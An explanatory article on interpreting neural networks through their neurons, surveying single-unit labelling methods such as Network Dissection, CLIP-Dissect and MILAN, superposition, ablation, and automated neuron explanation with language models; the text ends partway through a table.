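# Interpreting neural networks by their neurons: single units, neuron groups and distributed directions

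## What a neuron is and how the methods are classified

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output through many layers of intermediate numbers. A *neuron*, or unit, is one of those numbers together with the small calculation that produces it, and its value on a given input is its *activation*. Training adjusts the weights, the multipliers that link one layer to the next, until the outputs come out right, but it leaves no record of what any neuron is for. Researchers try to work that out afterwards by looking for single neurons that stand for something a person could name, groups of neurons that work together, and patterns spread across many neurons.

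### What a neuron computes

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example. Three neurons in one layer have activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron in the next layer multiplies these by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the results to get 0.666. The sum then passes through a nonlinearity, a fixed function that keeps the stack of layers from reducing to a single linear formula. Here it is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation stays at 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02 from the same inputs, so its activation is zero.

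In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a neuron applies the same weights to a small window at every position of its input. Its output is therefore a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows where in the image the neuron's pattern appears. Some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for one position within it, while Feucht and Bau use "neuron" for the whole filter and its map. The wider usage is more convenient for interpretation because methods such as Network Dissection can measure how well the whole map matches the outline of a labelled object.

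Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the stream, making it a running sum of everything computed so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

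The neurons sit inside the MLP block. Early transformers gave each of them a plain weighted sum and a nonlinearity, much as in the example above, but gated designs have largely replaced these. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted variant, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) lists Gemma-2 as a user of a close relative, GeGLU. A gated neuron has three fixed vectors: a gate vector *g*, an up vector *u* and an output vector *w*. Given the block's input *x*, it computes

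activation = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

and adds the activation times *w* to the residual stream. SiLU multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. Suppose the up product is −1.5. If the gate product is 2, SiLU gives 1.76 and the activation is −2.64. If the gate product is −2, SiLU gives only −0.24, and the activation is a feeble +0.36. A gated neuron can thus take either sign, and a strongly negative activation can be as meaningful as a strongly positive one. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines a neuron's activation and its contribution to the block in just this way.

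Because *w* never changes, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats a neuron as adding a fixed direction to the stream, with a strength and sign that depend on the context. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example in which the sign matters, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John. A concept label that fits a neuron's input side may therefore not fit its output side, or vice versa.

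### One word, two kinds of axis

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of work on language networks, uses "neuron" for a single dimension of the output of any component. By this definition, the output of one layer of BERT-base, an older language model, has 768 neurons, and the output of one of its attention heads has 64. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the term just as broadly, but acknowledges that it hides differences between neurons in different parts of a network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for the hidden values inside the MLP block.

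If we rotate the axes of the residual stream, and adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model computes exactly what it did before, apart from minor details of normalisation. So nothing in the architecture makes any one axis of the stream better suited to representing a concept than a diagonal direction between the axes.

Rotating the values in the MLP's hidden layer before the nonlinearity and rotating them back afterwards can change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each value separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the layer's computation depends on its axes, researchers call them a *privileged basis*. The description of the layer along these axes is the *neuron basis*.

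Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they described the MLP by its hidden activations as when they used its outputs, which lie along the axes of the residual stream. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had used the outputs, so the poor reputation of neurons may be partly due to measuring along the wrong kind of axis.

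### Polysemanticity and superposition

A *polysemantic* neuron activates in several seemingly unrelated contexts. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, which no single label would cover. Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as one concept, as Tigges and colleagues point out. Drawing on work on probing language models, Feucht and Bau note that a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals where a large one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. The small model's neuron would be polysemantic only if these three uses of capitals were treated as separate concepts.

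*Superposition* is a hypothesis about why such neurons exist. As Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues state it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, and these directions overlap. A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons treated as one unit of meaning. For example, two neurons span a plane, which has room for three directions at 120 degrees to each other. Each neuron then takes part in at least two features, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. A later layer can still distinguish the three features, but only if one is present at a time. In toy networks that Anthropic's interpretability researchers describe on the Transformer Circuits Thread, superposition arose in training when the useful features were sparse, meaning each was absent from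 most inputs.

The weights that define a direction are not part of the network, so researchers have to find them, for instance by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers disagree about whether any of this is needed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its standard examples of superposition, and that architectural flaws and weak tools made ordinary neurons look tangled.

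Neuroscientists have had a similar argument for decades. Some think the brain has "gnostic" cells, each of which fires only for one very specific concept, such as one's grandmother. Others think a population of cells represents the concept jointly, with no single cell being decisive. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that labelling single artificial neurons assumes something like the gnostic cell. The best-known evidence for such cells comes from a 2005 study of the human medial temporal lobe, in which one neuron fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors. Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of that study, has since come to doubt this line of work, according to Feucht and Bau.

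### Ablation, attribution, necessity and sufficiency

To *ablate* a neuron is to overwrite its activation and measure how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's average over a dataset, or, in a looser sense of ablation, its value on a contrasting input. Zero is the simplest choice but can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. In Arora and colleagues' verb test, the model is given "The parents", and the measure is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A neuron's effect is this measure in a normal run minus the same measure after ablation.

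An *attribution score* estimates that effect without making the change. The simplest version multiplies the gradient (the rate at which the output measure changes with the activation) by the amount the activation would change. Testing N neurons one by one takes on the order of N runs of the model, while a gradient method scores all of them in a small fixed number of runs. But because the network is not linear, the gradient at one point can give a poor estimate of the effect of a large change. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat gradient scores as only approximations to causal evidence.

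A set of neurons is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour, and *sufficient* if keeping it while removing the rest preserves the behaviour. Both are matters of degree. Arora and colleagues measure both on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every candidate unit ablated scores 0. They call the score with only the chosen set kept "faithfulness", which should be near 1, and the score with only that set ablated "completeness", which should be near 0 despite the name.

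*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that in pythia-1b, a small open language model, a set of 18 neurons and one attention head is nearly as necessary and sufficient for verb agreement as a pool with about 6,000 times as many MLP neurons. The paper does not present the set as the complete mechanism, because another attention head and some neurons active at prepositions also carry information about agreement.

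A neuron can fail the test of necessity even if it takes part in the behaviour in every normal run. Mueller and colleagues note that when researchers ablate an attention head, other heads sometimes take over its function. Duplication among neurons could have a similar effect, and Sajjad and colleagues cite an analysis of pre-trained language models that classed 85% of the neurons as redundant.

### Three published classifications

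Sajjad and colleagues sort the methods in the literature into five families. In *visualisation*, a person looks at a neuron's activations over some sentences and guesses the concept. *Corpus-based* methods count how often high activations and a concept occur together in a large body of text. They either start from a neuron and find the passages that activate it most, or start from a concept and rank neurons for it. *Probing* trains a small classifier to predict a labelled concept from the activations, then ranks neurons by their weights in the classifier. The *causal* family consists of ablation and attribution. The *miscellaneous* family covers other methods, such as clustering neurons with correlated activations or generating new sentences that maximise a neuron's activation. Generated sentences can correct a label, as with a neuron that looked like a detector of horse racing but turned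 out to respond to racing in general.

Methods in all the families can be compared on seven attributes: scope (one example or a whole dataset), input, output, scalability, and whether the method needs a human reader, needs labelled data, or has a link to the model's predictions. Only ablation and attribution have that link, but both have other limitations. An attribution score can show that a neuron mattered without showing what it represents, and an exact search for groups by ablation would have to try every combination of neurons.

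The survey also separates "focused" neurons, which capture a concept alone, from "group" neurons, which capture it only in combination. Which kind a study finds can depend on the penalty used to train its probe as well as on the network. An L1 penalty drives most weights to zero and so picks out a few individual neurons, whereas an L2 penalty spreads the weight over neurons that vary together and so favours groups.

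*Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, divides neuron studies into those of "individual units" and those of "specialization groups" that are jointly responsible for a task. The division is hard to apply. The survey puts universal neurons under groups, although a neuron is universal if it individually behaves alike in separately trained copies of a model. It puts the closely related "Rosetta neurons", which recur across different vision networks, under individual units. It also puts knowledge neurons there, although the method behind them returns a small set of top-scoring neurons for each fact. A researcher can study neurons one at a time and report hundreds of them, or search for a set and then describe each member, so a single label cannot record both how neurons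 were studied and how they were reported.

Mueller and colleagues classify methods by *mediator*, the part of the network on which a causal analysis acts. Their list includes whole layers, neurons and sets of neurons, attention heads, directions and larger subspaces that do not line up with neurons, and non-linear features, such as the circular arrangement that some models use to represent the days of the week. The type of mediator limits how researchers can search. A layer of *n* neurons has *n* single neurons, which can be tested one by one, but 2ⁿ possible sets, which are too many to test individually in practice. It also has infinitely many directions, so finding a good one requires optimisation, with or without labelled data. The scheme can classify both knowledge neurons and universal neurons, but it is harder to apply to the wider literature because it presupposes an intervention,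 and many neuron studies do not make one.

### Three questions for any study

Readers can combine the three schemes into a more practical test by identifying any study's unit, its kind of evidence, and where its search began.

| Study or method | Unit | Main evidence | Search began from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | one convolutional channel | it responds | a list of human concepts |
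| Probe with an L2 penalty | a weighted set of neurons | it predicts | a human concept |
| Universal neurons | one neuron at a time | it responds, alike in several copies | the network |
| Knowledge neurons | a small set for each fact | it causes | a human concept (the fact) |
| Verb agreement in pythia-1b | 18 neurons and an attention head | it causes | a behaviour chosen by people |
| Sparse autoencoder | a direction | it responds, until someone ablates it | the network |

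"It responds" means that activations are high when the concept is present. "It predicts" means that a classifier can recover the concept from the activations. That is a stronger result, but the rest of the network may not use the information, and a flexible classifier may have memorised the task. Mueller and colleagues warn that units often correlate with a concept without carrying its influence to the output, so probing alone can yield many false positives. "It causes" requires changing the neurons and measuring a change in the output. Causal evidence does not include the other two kinds, because a neuron can prove indispensable even when nobody knows what it represents.

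A researcher who starts from a human concept finds the neurons that best match it, even if the network's representations are organized differently, and can miss features that don't fit the concept. Starting from the network avoids that bias, but someone still has to name what the search finds, and the name can be wrong.

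## Matching single units to a list of concepts

One way to name a unit is to have a program choose the best fit from a list of candidate names. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) made this a standard procedure for convolutional networks, and later methods change parts of it. In these networks, a unit is a whole channel with its feature map. The language and tabular models discussed later have other kinds of units.

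### How Network Dissection scores a unit

The candidate names come from Broden, an image collection that Bau and colleagues put together from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels are masks, which mark the exact pixels that show the concept. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "black", "leg" and "cat".

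1. Run every image through the trained network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the value that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge the feature maps to the size of the concept masks and mark every pixel above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the unit's mask and the concept's mask, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. The counts run over the whole dataset, leaving out images with no labels of the concept's type. The result is the *intersection over union*, or IoU.
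5. Keep the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector for it if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 800, and 300 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 800 − 300 = 1,500 pixels, so the IoU is 300/1,500 = 0.2. That is five times the cut-off of 0.04, although 70% of the unit's active area lies outside the concept and the unit is inactive on more than 60% of the concept. An overlap of only 70 pixels would be enough for a unit with this active area to count as a detector of this concept, since 70/1,730 is just above 0.04.

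Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable, so the counts are best used to compare networks. ResNet had detectors for the most distinct concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. Randomly rotating one layer's representation removed 80% of its distinct detectors, so the matches also depend on the network's own axes.

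Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing people the image patches that activated each AlexNet unit most. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The program's labels did worse there because Broden has too few words for simple visual patterns. These percentages cover only units that people had already managed to interpret (194 of 256 in the last layer), so the success rate over all units could be lower.

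### Formulas instead of single words

In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", the closest single concept on its list, with an IoU of 0.05. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, let the label be a logical formula over the same concepts. The best formula they found with up to ten terms joins "bullring", "pitch", "tennis court", "baseball field" and several others by OR, excludes football fields and railings, and has an IoU of 0.17. The unit responds to sports fields in general.

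There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. The program keeps the ten best formulas, extends each with further concepts using AND, OR or NOT, scores the results by IoU and again keeps the best ten. This can discard a low-scoring formula that would have led to the best one if extended. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and notes that beam search does not establish whether better-aligned formulas exist.

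Over the layer's 512 units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten terms. Some of that gain is automatic, because allowing longer formulas adds candidates without removing any. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by eye and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. They often had to infer a concept that the formula didn't name. For example, one unit was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which they interpreted as vertical rails, a concept that Broden doesn't have.

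Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A unit here is one hidden value in the last layer before the output, and the concepts are mostly words and parts of speech. Several units followed crude rules, such as activating whenever the second sentence contains "nobody". In the scene network, the better a formula fitted a unit, the more accurate the network was on inputs that activated the unit (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language network the relation was reversed (−0.60). Their explanation is that a list of words can describe only shallow rules, so the units it describes well are the ones that rely on shortcuts.

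### Replacing the masks with CLIP

People have to draw Broden's masks by hand, which is expensive and limits the list to concepts that somebody has outlined. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) has a model draw the masks, so users can add or remove concepts. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, had already avoided masks by using CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One network turns images into vectors and the other turns text into vectors, and training makes the vectors similar when an image and a text belong together.

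CLIP-Dissect first computes the inner product of the CLIP vectors for every image and every word on a list, by default 20,000 common English words. Next it runs the same images through the network under study and averages each feature map, which gives one number per unit and image. The unit's label is the word whose CLIP scores best match those numbers across the images. The best of the matching rules that Oikarinen and Weng tried, SoftWPMI, has the form

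score = log P(word | the unit's top images) − λ log P(word)

The first term is high if CLIP gives the word a high probability for the images that activate the unit most. The second term lowers the score of words that would also fit the top images of many other units, and λ sets its weight. "Soft" means that each image has a probability of belonging to the top set. This probability falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest.

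Output units are convenient for testing these methods because the correct name for each unit is the name of its class. Oikarinen and Weng report that, for 267 output units of a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name 58% of the time and Network Dissection 44%, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's labels. CLIP-Dissect can also name things that never appear in the test images. It gave 46 of 118 dog-breed units the right breed using an image set with no dogs.

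Hidden units have no known correct labels, so paid raters compared each unit's label with the ten images that activate it most strongly. Their average agreement was 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. Words drawn at random from the list scored 2.61, so raters are rather generous. The errors often come from CLIP's associations and from averaging a unit's activations over the image, which discards their location. For example, a unit that seems to respond to stripes got the label "zebra", and one for blue got "underwater". Later systems drop the list and write free-text descriptions.

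### The Spider-Man neuron and the sentiment neuron

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) made CLIP's own units famous by reporting that some of them respond to one subject in several forms. OpenAI's shorter account, *multimodal neurons*, gives the example of a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. As Feucht and Bau describe it, Goh's team generated images that activate the unit strongly, collected real images that do the same, and identified the theme common to both. The team did not score the unit against a list of concepts. OpenAI likened the unit to the "Halle Berry" neuron in the human brain. Feucht finds the comparison odd, because CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions and could hardly do so without representing subjects at this level. It is surprising, however, that a single unit seems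 to represent one of these subjects.

The sentiment neuron is older and rests on stronger evidence. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text in sequence and carries a set of hidden values, or units, from one step to the next. One of this network's 4,096 units tracked whether the writer was pleased. A threshold on this unit alone separated favourable from unfavourable IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all the units.

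That figure counts every review in the test set, including those that activate the unit weakly, which a gallery of top examples would leave out. Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated reviews. The tone changed to match, although some of the negative reviews still contained a cheerful sentence. This result comes from one network trained only on reviews, where the writer's opinion probably helps predict much of the text, so it is not a good reason to expect such clear units for most concepts.

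### ConceptTracer

Researchers still use this approach on newer kinds of model. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) apply it to TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. They had it predict outcomes such as death in hospital from emergency-department records. The concepts were diagnosis codes at three levels of detail, from 24 broad groups to 354 specific conditions. The units are the 192 values that each of the model's 24 layers outputs for the column to be predicted. These are axes of a layer's output, which are not necessarily a privileged basis.

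ConceptTracer computes two measures for each pair of unit and concept. *Saliency* is the mutual information between the unit's activation and the presence of the diagnosis (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It has no sign, so a unit whose activation falls for heart failure can score as high as one whose activation rises. *Selectivity* is the unit's saliency for one concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the concepts on the list.

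Selectivity therefore depends on the length of the list. A unit with a saliency of 0.2 for one concept and 0.01 for every other has a selectivity of 0.2/0.43, or about 0.47, on a list of 24 concepts. On a list of 354, its selectivity is 0.2/3.73, or about 0.05, though the unit is just as specialised. Knauer and colleagues saw this in their results, where the broad diagnoses formed a cluster with high selectivity and the narrower ones a cluster with low selectivity.

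To rule out chance, they shuffled the diagnoses among the patients many times and kept only pairs whose real scores stood out from the shuffled ones. Fewer than 1% of the units passed. One of these, in the first layer, responds to disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance, and much less to the neighbouring diagnosis of volume depletion. Another, in a late layer, responds to diseases of the circulatory system as a group. The test is strict because it has to correct for more than a million pairs, so it may have missed weaker links between the remaining units and diagnoses. But the result gives little support to the idea that a typical unit in this model stands for a diagnosis.

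### From "best match" to "detects"

All these programs return the best match on their list, even if the right concept isn't on it. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Network Dissection works only as well as its dataset. ConceptTracer's selectivity has the same limit, because it counts only the diagnoses on the list. A unit that tracked a patient's age, for example, could look selective for a disease of old age.

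The activation threshold also affects which labels a unit can receive. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel falls on the concept. With the same mask, a concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04. These limits are approximate because the score leaves out some of the images. A later version of Network Dissection, which Feucht and Bau describe, uses the top 1% of activations. For the same network, this doubles the maximum IoU for large concepts and halves it for very small ones.

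A label based on a unit's strongest activations gives little information about its weaker ones, whatever the exact threshold. Oikarinen and Weng took units that their method had labelled well and sampled images that activated them less strongly. The labels fitted the top 0.1% of images, but by the top 1% and 5% many images were only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours stayed more accurate than labels for objects. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) address this problem by dividing a unit's activations into several ranges and finding a formula for each.

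The sharpest criticism comes from Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They examined an AlexNet unit in a layer where each unit is a single number. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show a monarch butterfly, so it looks like a perfect monarch detector. But the test set had 1,241 monarchs, and 95% of them activated the unit less than those 60 images did, including 72 that did not activate it at all. The label is still inaccurate at the lower threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else. More than 99% of the images above that threshold show something else, because monarchs are so rare among the roughly 720,000 images that even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than there are monarchs.

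Gale and colleagues also retested the "bus detectors" that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up to the original paper, had identified in three networks. These units had IoU scores between 0.04 and 0.17. On 100,000 photographs, 300 of them of buses, every unit was more active on average for buses than for other things. But each unit had fewer than 60 buses among the 100 images that activated it most, and several had none, including the unit with the highest bus score in its network. The retest used one label per photograph instead of the original pixel masks, so a bus in the background of a street scene would have counted as an error. That difference seems unlikely to explain why some units had no buses in their top 100.

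Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to be called a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They consider a modest standard: at some threshold, the unit should respond to more than half of the images in the category, and most of the images it responds to should belong to that category. The butterfly unit doesn't meet this standard at any threshold.

Looking only at top images also cannot reveal that a label is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that is active only for pets. The test set has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

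| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Judged by the active images alone, "animal" is as good as "pet". Judged by how reliably the labelled images activate the unit, "dog" and "cat" are as good as "pet". Only the IoU picks out the right answer. (The names of the two shares vary. Gale and colleagues call the share of active images that fit the label "precision", while Oikarinen and colleagues call it "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

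Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for 18 scoring measures. They took a correct label and either removed half of its positive examples at random or added an equal number of false ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. The share of active images that fit the label never dropped when they added false examples. IoU and the correlation between label and activation passed both tests. On units whose function is known, correlation ranked correct labels above incorrect ones more reliably than IoU did, probably because it uses the whole range of activations and needs no threshold. Network Dissection, which uses IoU, therefore has a reasonable measure for choosing among labels. Its weak step is the next one, which counts a unit as a detector of its best-scoring label if the score exceeds 0.04.

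### What a label licenses

The evidence for unit 106 supports the claim that, on the Broden images, the places where the unit is most active overlap with sports fields more than with anything else the search tried. It doesn't follow that the unit is active for most sports fields, that it would behave the same way on other images, or that the network uses it to recognise sports fields. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a label as causal proof that a model encodes a concept. They add that a missing label does not prove that the concept is absent, since the concept may not be on the list or may be spread over several neurons.

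Their own experiments give some evidence that the network uses the concepts in the labels. One unit that contributes to the prediction "swimming hole" has a label meaning water that is not blue. When they coloured the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", both in the network they had studied and in several others. Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", though only in the network they had studied. The labels were good enough to suggest edits that worked, but an igloo in a corridor changes the activations of many units at once, and any of them could have caused the new prediction. To show that the labelled unit was responsible, a researcher would have to change that unit without changing the picture, for instance by ablation.

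## Describing neurons in sentences and scoring the descriptions

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) found a unit in a scene classifier that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. A list of concepts is unlikely to have an entry for such a unit. Their program, MILAN, writes a phrase for each unit instead of choosing from a list. The units it describes are mostly channels of convolutional networks. In the language models discussed below, except BERT, a neuron is a hidden value of an MLP block.

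### Captions for image units

MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a unit most and marks the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. It then looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

score(*d*) = log P(*d* | the regions) − λ log P(*d*)

This score has the same form as CLIP-Dissect's, but it uses the probabilities that a person would write *d* about these regions and about units in general. With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the regions. Maximising this gave clumsy phrases because it penalises common words such as "the", so Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2.

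Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0001. Then "animals" scores −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −3.22 + 1.84 = −1.38, so the more specific phrase scores higher even though it is the less likely caption.

Two networks supply the probabilities. They were trained on descriptions that paid annotators wrote for about 20,000 units in seven vision networks, with three annotators per unit. *CoSy* (2024), a later paper on evaluating descriptions, notes that the need for this dataset limits MILAN's use on other tasks.

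Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks that they had left out of its training. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, to compare its phrases with the annotators'. On an AlexNet trained to recognise objects, MILAN scored 0.38, Network Dissection 0.24 and Mu and Andreas's logical formulas 0.01. The comparison favours MILAN because it had learned how annotators write, while the other methods return single words or formulas. Captioning without the second term scored 0.34, so most of MILAN's lead came from the captions. MILAN made some large errors, such as giving the description "noodle dishes" to a unit that responds to yellow and green animals, food and instruments.

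In a more practical test, Hernandez and colleagues tried using MILAN's descriptions to help repair a network. They trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, and tested it on pictures with random names written on them. Its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 points. The gain was 3.1 points when they chose how many units to delete without using the misleading pictures. Deleting units without regard to their descriptions raised accuracy by less than one point.

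### One model explains, another simulates

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the annotators with GPT-4. They used it to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, set out the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
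2. Give these texts, with the neuron's activation on each token, to an *explainer* model, which writes a short description.
3. Give the description and some further texts, without the activations, to a *simulator* model, which predicts the activation on each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If *s*ᵢ is the simulated activation on token *i*, *a*ᵢ is the real one, and *s̄* and *ā* are their averages, then

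score = Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*a*ᵢ − *ā*) / √[Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² × Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²]

A score of 1 means the two sets of values rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

The average score was only 0.151. OpenAI reports in its summary of the work that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Scores were also lower in later layers, and Atkinson and Feucht note that they dropped sharply when the model being studied was larger.

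Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of texts may contain hardly any activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. This makes the score easier to compute but can hide a description that is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every activation but also predicts many that never happen. Suppose the simulator follows this description exactly, and take one token from each text:

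| Token | Number of texts | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| some other word | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "stop" elsewhere, as in "bus stop" | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The score is 1 on the first ten texts, which resemble a mix of top and random texts. When the last five are included, the average real activation is 3.33 and the average simulated activation is 6.67. The numerator is then 166.7, each sum of squares is 333.3, and the score falls to 0.5.

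Random texts seldom include the revealing cases. If a fraction *p* of all texts contains one, five random texts will include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p*. For a case found in one text in a thousand, that is 0.5%. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made this calculation in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and also measured how often high-scoring descriptions go wrong.

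### False alarms and misses

Huang and colleagues sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They counted Type I errors, in which a string fits the description but does not activate the neuron, and Type II errors, in which a string activates the neuron but does not fit the description. To look for Type I errors, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and place them in sentences. To look for Type II errors, they searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those strings fit the description.

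On average, 64% of the strings that fit a description activated its neuron (the precision), and 50% of the strings that activated a neuron fit its description (the recall). The mean F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

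The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, so some of the misses may be weak responses that a short description could reasonably leave out. The false alarms are harder to excuse, because the neuron was not active at all. Within this group, a higher original score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but the original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and a relation would be hard to detect in such a narrow range.

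Vague wording makes some descriptions hard to test. For example, "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could include or exclude question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

The two tests that Oikarinen and colleagues ran on scoring measures help to locate the fault. Correlation passes both when it covers all inputs, but not when it covers only top and random ones. The table shows how often each version fell, as it should, for a scene classifier:

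| Inputs used for the correlation | Layer | Fell after removing correct labels | Fell after adding false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | output | 99% | 99% |
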